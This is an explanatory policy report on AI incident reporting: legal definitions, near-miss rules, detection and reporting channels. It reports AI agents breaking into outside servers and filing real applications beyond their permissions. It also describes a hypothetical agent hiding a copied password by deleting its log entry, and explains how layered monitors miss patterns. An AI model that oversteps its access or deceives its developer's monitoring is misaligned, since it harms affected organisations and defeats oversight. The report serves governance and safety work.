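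The team then asked 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries, in 11 groups, to draw futures wheels. Some groups started from the tool's list and the others from a list by 45 AI practitioners. The groups with the tool's list found more risks, especially systemic ones. This is good evidence that simulation can suggest risks, but not that the extra risks are real. The tool's list also contained more systemic risks to begin with, which may explain part of the effect. The team gave unhealthy reliance on a chatbot at the expense of real relationships as an example of a harm that other tools tend to miss, but this is close to "overreliance on AI", which was already among MIT's 24 known risks.

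### Stock plots and unread transcripts

Language models train on novels, film scripts and news reports, where things tend to go wrong dramatically, and their simulations may be dramatic in the same way. ESRRSim has to flag drafts that reuse a stock plot, such as a monitoring system that happens to be offline or a boss who demands something unethical. GPT-4's stories about social cohesion all involved polarisation, even when the prompt specified a different harm. In Rivera and colleagues' war games, GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model not trained on human feedback, so its behaviour was probably closest to its original training text, but one model is too few to be sure that this explains the escalation.

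Organisers can test for this by changing the wording. If "the AI" takes over a simulated hospital's schedule but "the booking software" with the same powers doesn't, the word "AI" probably prompted the takeover. Dull failures are harder to check for. An expired certificate can shut down a real hospital's systems, but it may never come up in a simulation because it makes a poor story.

Someone also has to read the results, and at ten minutes each, the 11,572 answers in the ESRRSim study would take one person about 1,930 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work. Rare outcomes are easy to miss. An outcome that occurs once in 1,000 runs needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and a reviewer who then reads 200 random transcripts has only about an 18% chance of seeing it.

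A language model can group the transcripts, as it does documents, but it may put an unfamiliar outcome into a familiar group. It is more reliable to have the simulation also record events as numbers, which an ordinary program can search for anything unusual. In the visa office, comparing the number of forms approved with the number opened would reveal the bundling before anyone had read a transcript.

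## Deciding which events to report, and what the law requires

No regulator could read a full record of what real AI systems do, so a reporting threshold has to pick out the events worth hearing about. This choice limits what anyone can learn. Suppose that AI agents try ten times in a year to log in to other companies' servers. Nine attempts fail because the server also requires a code from the owner's phone. The tenth succeeds on a server without that check. If the rule covers only harm, the regulator gets one report about one careless company. If it also covers near misses, the regulator gets ten reports and can see that the phone code stopped every agent that encountered it.

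### What counts as an incident

The OECD calls an event an AI incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, certain legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to such harm. This term covers both near misses and dangerous conditions, so the nine failed logins would be in the same category as a wrongly set permission that no agent has used.

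The AI Incident Database includes near misses. Its definition begins "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment", and the word "alleged" lets its editors list an event before anyone has proved what the AI system did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions with several others. One, from a repository called AIAAIC, includes events that could cause harm, but only if they are public, so a break-in that a company keeps secret isn't an incident until it becomes known.

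*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), from the Georgetown research centre CSET, proposes a definition of an incident for a reporting law. It starts from the OECD's list of harms but also counts near misses. Each report would include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical details of the system, who was affected and the circumstances. An analyst could then compare a near miss with a harm event field by field, for example to check whether both involved the same kind of permission. An earlier paper, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), proposed combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from citizens, which would let people outside a company describe what its staff had missed.

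Legislators have mostly chosen narrower definitions than these. A company can face a penalty for breaking a reporting law, so the law has to specify fairly precisely when to report. The laws probably rely so heavily on harm because it is easier to recognise than an event that might have caused harm.

### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". An event qualifies if an AI system directly or indirectly causes one of the following:

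- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, to report serious incidents to national authorities. It doesn't require them to report near misses. Providers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other cases.

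Article 73 will have little practical effect for a while. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

A separate rule in Article 55 already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible remedies. The article doesn't set a deadline in days, but developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to report within two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

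Because both duties use the same definition, a developer doesn't have to report an attack by its own agent if somebody stops it before it does serious harm. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry, which GovAI also criticises.

### California's four kinds of incident

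California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model has systemic-risk capabilities. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

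1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

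A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The law excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model didn't materially contribute.

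A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage, as a California Assembly committee explains in its analysis of the bill. An attack that cut a company's market value by $1 billion therefore wouldn't reach the threshold through that loss alone.

The first three kinds of incident all require harm. If a thief copies the weights of a leading model and nobody is hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident, even though the thief may be able to run the model without its safeguards. Most cyberattacks and most unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems meet none of the four definitions, although the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave both as examples of what companies would have to report.

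### How deception can count without harm

The fourth kind is the exception, because it depends on what the model's behaviour demonstrates about the risk of a catastrophe and doesn't require anyone to be hurt. Suppose an agent working on a developer's own software finds a password for the company's security system. It keeps a copy and deletes the entry in its activity log that would have revealed this. The event could qualify before the agent ever uses the password. It would have to meet five conditions, though:

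- The model uses deceptive techniques. An agent that openly ignores an instruction hasn't deceived anyone, and neither has one that uses a permission its developer set wrongly.
- It deceives its own developer. Tricking a customer or another company doesn't count.
- The deception is meant to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. Falsely claiming to have finished a task usually wouldn't be enough.
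- It happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This excludes the lies that testers provoke on purpose.
- It demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The exclusion for evaluations doesn't necessarily cover everything a model does during a test. For example, a test of whether a model can hack into a server isn't designed to make the model deceive its developer, so the event could still qualify if the model hides its actions from the people running the test.

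The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. The law doesn't define "materially", which leaves room for two readings, and the developer is the first to judge. It could argue that one deleted log entry is little evidence of a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A regulator could reply that an agent would need to escape monitoring to cause a catastrophe, so an agent that has learned to do so is more dangerous, whatever it was hiding.

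### When the clock starts

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Read literally, the 24-hour rule covers only events that already belong to one of the four kinds of critical safety incident, which is an odd limit for a rule about imminent danger. Suppose an agent took control of a hospital's ventilators without deceiving its developer. While the patients were in danger but still unharmed, the event wouldn't yet be a critical safety incident, so the rule wouldn't require a warning. Other laws might require one, and any sensible company would call the hospital anyway.

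The initial report can be short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend it later. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

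The number of incidents therefore matters. Sidhu and colleagues list repeated failures as an unsolved problem of definition, since a failure that recurs could count as one incident or many. For example, Anthropic's model filed 20 visa applications on a real government website. If a law with California's penalties covered such events, a developer that reported none of them might face a maximum penalty of $1 million or $20 million, depending on whether the state counted one violation or 20.

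The law also doesn't define "discover". Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to settle on a meaning themselves. A developer could start the clock when its software records an unusual action, when an engineer first looks at the record, or when a lawyer decides that the event qualifies. These moments could be weeks apart. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so an outsider may well notice an incident first. Cal OES accepts confidential reports from members of the public, but the law lets it choose whether to review them, while requiring it to review reports from developers.

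### New York and the proposals of late 2026

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version covered events linked to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version instead adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. New York's reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, but a developer with nothing to report in California will usually have nothing to report in New York.

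California may soon change its own law. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts. The recommendations include wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "full incident reporting".

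The shorter deadline would do much less than a wider definition because it would speed up only the reports that the law already requires. Anthropic took about two months, until late September, to detect the false tip that its model had sent to the police in July. Even if California's law had covered the tip, a 48-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by only 13 days.

At the federal level, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that a few days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The next day, NIST and two security agencies published a set of voluntary practices.

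SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own incident reporting, if the federal reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. The federal document doesn't have to require reports to California, so if the Office approved one, the state might no longer receive reports from developers who follow it.

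All these state rules focus on developers of the largest models, which is a limitation. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration that freely available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapted as it spread. If criminals released such a worm, there might be no frontier developer to report it. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it.

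### One event under each rule

Suppose a large developer tests how well an agent can hack. A wrongly set permission lets the agent reach the internet, where it tries to break into another company's server. In one version, the server rejects it; in the other, the agent gets in and copies files with customers' personal data, which costs the company $2 million but injures nobody. In both versions, the agent hides nothing from its developer, and the model is large enough to meet every size threshold in the rules.

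| Rule or definition | Reaches the internet and stops | Tries the server and fails | Gets in and copies files |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Hazard | Incident |
| AI Incident Database | Doubtful | Included as near harm | Included |
| Georgetown proposal | Doubtful | Included as a near miss | Included |
| EU, Article 73 | No report | No report | No report |
| EU, general-purpose models | No report | No report | Possibly a report |
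| California, SB 53 | No report | No report | No report |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | No report | No report | No report |
| Federal "control incident" (voluntary) | Possibly | Probably | Yes |

None of the three laws requires a developer to report the wrongly set permission by itself, before the agent uses it.

Article 73 doesn't apply to any of the versions, because the agent isn't a high-risk system on the EU market. The duty for general-purpose models might apply to the successful break-in if the loss of personal data breached EU data-protection law or the damage was serious enough. Whether it applies could therefore depend on which files the agent happened to copy, although the failure at the developer was the same in each case.

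California's law doesn't require a report even when the agent gets in, because the $2 million loss is far below the law's $1 billion threshold, nobody is hurt and the agent doesn't deceive its developer. State officials took a similar view of the real break-in at Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Small changes to the example can change whether the developer must report the event. If the break-in shuts down a clinic's equipment and a patient is injured, it probably becomes California's third kind of incident, loss of control causing bodily injury, and the developer has 15 days to report it. If the agent instead edits its log to hide the attempt from the developer's monitor, the fourth kind might apply even if the server rejects the attempt. The developer would then have to decide whether the deception demonstrated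 a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

### Should near misses be mandatory?

GovAI would change most of the "no report" entries. Its brief of September 2026 makes seven recommendations:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
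4. Require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent that took it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

In California, the first recommendation would make a bigger difference than the second. SB 53's definition of an incident isn't limited to models the public can use, and its report form must already include a question about internal use. The law may not cover models still in training, because a half-trained model may not yet have used 10²⁶ operations. But the invented test agent's behavior isn't reportable mainly because it does too little harm, whatever stage the agent has reached.

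The recommendations on tracing and data would make the first recommendation workable. If an outside company finds that an agent tried to log in, the company needs to know whose agent it was. The developer then needs a record of what the agent did and who had changed its permissions. Sidhu and colleagues warn that these records raise privacy concerns because they can include what users typed.

The purpose of California's SB 53 is an argument for including near misses. According to *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks to improve later policies. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If agents keep breaking into companies without injuring anyone, the summary could leave out nearly all the evidence legislators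 need.

The events of summer 2026 also suggest that companies find more incidents when they have a reason to look. Matias and Zhang note that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A duty to report near misses might lead companies to search for such incidents before there is a scandal.

It could also have the opposite effect, because if the reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an event, a company that monitors its agents less will discover fewer events and have fewer to report. This is a serious weakness in a mandatory scheme, and a higher penalty for failing to report could make it worse. A law that requires reports therefore probably has to require monitoring too. OpenAI has proposed a similar requirement for California. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California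 to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

The objection that reporting is a burden predates these incidents. When California was considering SB 53, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that the bill would make developers spend time and resources on "hypothetical risks" rather than demonstrable harms. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill. The objection is weak against requiring reports of break-ins by agents, since these have now happened, but it is stronger against a rule that covers everything unusual an agent does.

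By a rough calculation, mandatory reporting would take far more work from developers than from officials. Developers were already investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour in 2026. Suppose they had to report 20,000 of them. If an official spent half an hour on each report, reading them all would take 10,000 hours, or a year's work for five or six people, which is manageable. But if developers spent 20 hours investigating each case, they would need 400,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 200 people. The rule should let developers investigate cases with the same cause together, which would save most of that time.

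The bigger problem for the officials is noticing the important reports. An official who has read 300 reports about agents fetching harmless web pages may not give a serious one the attention it needs. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for timely and actionable information to reach the right people.

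Companies also have reason to fear lawsuits. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents in the same week that the state published its recommendations. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but its incident provisions don't bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it. A company might therefore write accurate reports that reveal as little as possible. GovAI's proposed safe harbours are meant to address this.

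Regulators could instead require companies to report harm and let them choose whether to report near misses. Wei and Heim use nine case studies from safety-critical industries to examine how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. If reporting AI near misses is purely voluntary, a regulator can't tell whether a company that reports none has had none or has chosen not to report them.

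### Reporting when a barrier fails

A rule could instead depend on which barrier failed. A developer would have to report when an agent got past any barrier the developer relied on. The developer would have to report faster if none of its own barriers remained and only someone else's defences or luck could prevent harm.

Suppose a developer's test agents try to reach the internet 5,000 times in a month (the numbers are invented). The network blocks 4,960 attempts, and the other 40 get through because one permission was set wrongly. Of these, 37 reach ordinary web pages. In the other three, agents try to log in to outside servers, and one login attempt succeeds.

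| Rule | What the developer sends |
|---|---|
| Only harm | At most one report |
| Every event that could have led to harm | Up to 5,000 reports |
| Failed barriers | Four reports and a monthly count |

Under the last rule, the 4,960 blocked attempts only need to be counted, because the barrier worked. The count is still useful because a sudden rise would show that agents were testing the barrier more often. One report covers the wrong permission and all 40 attempts that passed through it. Each of the three login attempts gets its own urgent report, because the developer had no way left to stop it. The duty to report is the same whether or not the outside server had a good password.

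The voluntary federal definition of a control incident is already close to this, since it concerns agents that compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed. OpenAI's proposal is narrower, because it concerns another organisation's security and confidential information. It probably wouldn't cover the visa applications, because the model used a public form and didn't need to break into anything.

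A simple barrier rule could miss them too, if the developer had never thought to put a barrier between the practice form and the real one. The rule should also cover any unauthorised action an agent takes on an outside system, whether or not a barrier existed. It would also need to keep a separate trigger for harm, because a chatbot can give somebody dangerous medical advice while every barrier works as intended.

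Developers could also avoid reports by having fewer barriers, since a company that relies only on a firewall would have only firewall failures to report. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they reduce catastrophic risks and protect their models, and a regulator could use those descriptions to decide which barriers count. But the companies write the descriptions, and would have a reason to promise less if every promise could lead to a report. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum list of barriers for each kind of test and treating a missing barrier as a failure.

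## Setting up a reporting channel that people will use

A reporting rule has no effect on events that nobody notices. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI discovered this only in August, during a review of 50 petabytes of data that followed the Hugging Face break-in. It told the Australian government on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox. Only better detection could have led OpenAI to discover the access sooner, but a better channel could have shortened the delay between discovery and notification, which lasted at least ten days and perhaps nearly six weeks.

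### Noticing that something almost happened

Sidhu and colleagues explain that developers monitor their systems in layers. Fast filters screen a model's inputs and outputs while it runs, and slower, more thorough classifiers examine whatever the filters flag. Other programs periodically search stored logs for failures that the live filters can't detect. For example, an agent might try one password on each of 300 outside servers. A filter that checks each action separately could let all 300 attempts through, because a single login looks ordinary. A weekly review of the logs could reveal the pattern, but only after the attempts were over.

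More sensitive monitors would catch more, but would also give people more alerts to check. Some signals never reach the developer, because they are in the records of a cloud provider or a business that built its product on the model.

People notice some of what monitors miss. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024 in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The false alarm rate was also higher, at 11.0% against 3.8%. This was partly because the services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from older ones. Users often had to point out bad answers because a service can produce nonsense quickly and without an error message.

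The 38.3% is a share of the incidents that somebody noticed, so it doesn't show how many incidents both people and monitors missed. Most of the incidents were also ordinary service failures. Poor performance and failed deployments accounted for 85.5% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth. The study is good evidence that monitors for a new technology leave gaps, but we can't use it to estimate how many near misses by agents those monitors fail to detect.

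An organisation can estimate its total number of near misses by comparing the ones its monitors find with the ones its staff report. In an invented example, monitors find 60 near misses in a year, staff report 30, and ten appear on both lists. The monitors found a third of the events that staff reported. If they also found a third of all near misses, there were about 180, and 100 of them are on neither list. The true total is probably higher, because staff and monitors are both likely to notice the most conspicuous events.

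Users are less likely to report near misses than failures, since people don't complain about a break-in that failed. The best place to detect a near miss is often the barrier that stopped it. A firewall can record every connection it blocks, and the software in which people approve an agent's actions can include a button for "I rejected this because it looked dangerous". Sidhu and colleagues report that other high-risk fields build this kind of surveillance into their detection systems, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

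### Seven choices

Whoever notices an event needs somewhere to report it. Wei and Heim identify seven choices that shape a reporting system.

| Choice | Options | What speaks for each |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning produces candid accounts of causes. Accountability gives companies a reason to stop unsafe practices. |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or outsiders may report to a company, a regulator or another body | Employees know the causes, while users and victims see effects that a company misses. Regulators can order changes, but reporters often trust other bodies more. |
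| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Separate channels can keep exploitable security flaws secret. A joint channel suits events that are of several types. |
| How far the event got | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Earlier stages provide more cases to learn from. Harm events are rarer and easier to define. |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | A mandate reaches companies that would rather keep quiet. Voluntary reports can cover events outside any legal definition. |
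| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open reports are easiest to verify. Confidential ones allow follow-up questions, and anonymous ones protect people who trust nobody. |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing helps others avoid the same failure, and publication lets outsiders learn too. Audits and regulatory action can deal with a company that won't change. |

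People tend to report problems to whoever they dealt with directly. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. So someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot in a bank's app will probably complain to the bank. Unless the bank knows where to send the complaint, the model's developer may never hear of it.

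Several groups of reporters are better than one, even if one group supplies most of the reports. Air traffic staff submitted 7% of the reports in an American database of collisions between wildlife and aircraft, and added details to another 7% that others had also reported. But reporters shouldn't have to work out which of many channels to use. In the US, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for companies to report cybersecurity incidents. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better model, because it takes reports of incidents ranging from pollution to railway accidents and forwards each one to the right agency.

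Anonymity has a drawback too, since it can prevent follow-up questions. If someone anonymously reports only that an agent "got out of the test", nobody can ask them which account it used. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel recommend an interface through which outside researchers can stay anonymous and still discuss the problem with the developer. A password-protected message box would be enough for this, and would remove much of the advantage that confidential reports have over anonymous ones.

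### Why one scheme rarely serves two goals

Suppose an engineer gives a test agent internet access by mistake. A useful report might explain that she copied the settings from an old test because the new ones kept failing, and that her manager knew. Someone trying to prevent a repeat would learn that the new settings need repair and that staff habitually avoid them. A regulator deciding on a fine would read the same explanation as an admission by the engineer, her manager and the company. If the regulator is going to see the report, the company's lawyers will probably cut it to "an incorrect setting allowed network access", which is true but of almost no use in preventing a repeat.

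Learning and accountability also call for opposite choices on most other points. A scheme for learning works best if reports are voluntary and confidential, cover near misses and go to a body that can't punish anyone. A scheme for accountability usually needs mandatory reports about serious harm, with names, sent to a body that can punish. Wei and Heim found that few real systems pursue both. They add that regulators may not want many reports, because a long list of failures can make the regulator look bad.

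Keeping only the learning scheme would be a mistake. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. They suggest running separate systems. After a serious break-in, the developer would give the regulator the facts that the law requires, and the engineer would give her full account to the learning scheme. Filing one report wouldn't excuse anyone from filing the other.

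Reports are hardest to keep confidential after a disaster. Victims, journalists and legislators will want to see them, often for good reasons, but if the receiving body hands over a report once, people considering a report will expect it to do so again. The receiving body therefore needs a rule on access before the first report arrives, preferably one set in law, because engineers who risk their careers by reporting have little reason to trust a promise that depends on the current director's goodwill.

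### How the aviation scheme gets candid reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System shows how such a separation can work. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, who flies small aircraft, describes using the system after he clipped the corner of busy airspace in California that pilots need permission to enter. Another radio call had drowned out the part of the controller's message that said whether he could enter or had to stay out. Nobody was in danger, but in worse conditions the same misunderstanding could have killed people, as a similar one did near Dulles.

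His report went through four steps:

1. He sent it to NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots or airlines and has no commercial interest in the result.
2. NASA protected his identity. It removes identifying details from reports before others can use them.
3. Because he filed promptly, he received limited immunity for an inadvertent violation. The FAA, which does regulate pilots, also can't use reports to the scheme in enforcement, with certain exceptions.
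4. NASA makes the lessons public through an open database and a bulletin called CALLBACK, which any pilot can read.

Each step removes a reason to stay silent. Pilots who had to report to the FAA would be confessing to the body that can punish them. If their names stayed on the reports, their employers might identify them. Immunity rewards them for reporting, and the bulletin shows them that somebody reads the reports. The immunity has to be limited, because pilots would have little reason to obey the rules if they could break them on purpose and escape punishment by filing a form.

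The FAA involved the industry early in the design, and Wei and Heim count this among the reasons for the scheme's success. The reporting procedure doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since NASA also runs a similar scheme for railways that few companies have joined.

### SAFE, a draft modelled on aviation

The Open Secure AI Alliance wants to build something similar for AI. Nvidia announced this coalition of technology companies in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face incident, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software, now runs it. On 4 August the alliance opened a public consultation on the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to the foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat contributed to the draft.

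According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report when an AI system enters or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. An operator who believed the target was a simulation would still have to report. This matters because many of the known intrusions began as tests.

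Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe these deadlines:

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about any credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on the fixes |

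Members would also preserve prompts, permissions, credentials and records of what the agent did. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, compared the harness (the software through which a model uses its tools) to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison holds only if the agent can't alter or erase the record, so a copy should go somewhere the agent has no permission to write.

The 30-day public report is an important difference from the aviation scheme. Pilots can tell NASA everything because their names will never be published with their reports, but a SAFE member that reports candidly in the first week knows it may have to publish an account in the fourth. The draft allows for legal, security and investigative constraints, which a cautious company could use to publish very little. SAFE would therefore provide some accountability as well as learning, but may achieve less of each than two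 separate schemes would.

It isn't clear that SAFE will ever start. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed the draft as the current request for comments. A month later, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds of companies that wanted to join the alliance. No final text or launch appears to have followed.

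Membership is a more serious problem than the delay. The alliance has more than 100 members, but they don't include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, the four developers whose models' intrusions the Associated Press listed. SAFE could still hear about such events from the targets, since Hugging Face is a member. But a target can describe only what reached its servers, not what instructions the agent had or which of the developer's barriers failed.

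### Two channels that already take reports

FLARE-AI is for people outside the companies. A prompt that defeats one chatbot's safeguards will often work on others, but reporting it to a dozen organisations can take a day or more of filling in forms. FLARE-AI, which Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, needs only one report. The reporter fills in six required fields and up to 30 optional ones, and sees only the questions that fit the case. The software then selects the relevant developers, security bodies and incident databases, and the reporter chooses which of them to send it to.

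When it opened in July 2026, FLARE-AI could deliver reports directly to only a few organisations. Reporters can download their report and send it to others themselves. The system accepts hazards as well as incidents, so it could collect reports of dangerous flaws before they cause harm. However, it mainly delivers reports. It has no central analysts to investigate each one, as NASA does, so its value depends on what the recipients do with them.

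The US patient-safety organisation ECRI has run a free, confidential channel for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. In August 2026, it extended the channel to errors and near misses with AI tools (ECRI, 2026). Clinicians and hospitals can report a mistake whether it reached a patient or somebody caught it first. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they warn manufacturers, health-care providers and regulators.

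ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% weren't sure whether they had encountered a wrong output. The sample is small and may not represent all hospitals, but if a third of people in these jobs can't tell, many clinicians probably won't know when they have something to report. Showing clinicians examples of typical errors might help more than improving the reporting form.

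| | Who reports | Who receives the report | What the reporter gets back | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation scheme | Anyone in the aviation system | NASA | Limited immunity for prompt reports, and public lessons | Running since the 1970s |
| SAFE | Member organisations | An industry exchange | Shared analysis and recommended safeguards | Draft |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Developers, security bodies and databases | A copy of the report in a standard format | Demonstration |
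| ECRI | Clinicians and health-care organisations | An independent non-profit | The results of the investigation | Open |

ECRI's channel is closest to the aviation scheme because an independent body receives the reports, investigates them and replies. But it covers only health care, and the people who report usually know little about how the developer built the tool.

The people who know about incidents work for the developers. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a process through which any employee can flag a suspected incident. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* says that cases ready for disclosure become public within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases can take longer. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company's senior safety and alignment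 leaders decide which cases need further investigation. These leaders have the logs and can act at once, but they work for the company that the report may embarrass. An employee whose report leads to no action therefore needs someone outside the company to turn to.

### Can AI copy what made the aviation scheme work?

Accascina mainly criticizes SAFE for having no public body in NASA's role, since governments would take part only as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation answers that no single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings. That would protect vendors from one another, but it would not protect the public when vendors share an interest, such as keeping an embarrassing pattern quiet.

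He wants public-interest bodies such as the OECD to help define SAFE's categories and distribute its lessons, without a veto or access to confidential reports. He doesn't want governments to run SAFE or delay it. The lessons would be public by default, and the company involved could correct errors but not decide alone what is safe to publish. He wants this done now because ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, was set up on private-sector lines in 1998 and took until 2016 to gain wider legitimacy. These proposals would improve what SAFE produces, but they wouldn't change who receives the reports. One alternative recipient is NIST, and Wei and Heim mention bills in Congress that would establish or explore voluntary reporting there. NIST writes standards and doesn't regulate AI developers, so its position would be much closer to NASA's.

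Immunity is harder to transfer. Commenting on Accascina's article, a reader, Justin Philip Flores, doubted that lawmakers would offer it to AI companies after a summer of containment failures. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists, but that doesn't answer the objection. A pilot's immunity covers one person's honest mistake, and the pilot is usually on board and shares the danger. A developer decides how much to spend on safeguards, but the harm may fall on others, so immunity could reduce the company's financial incentive to be careful.

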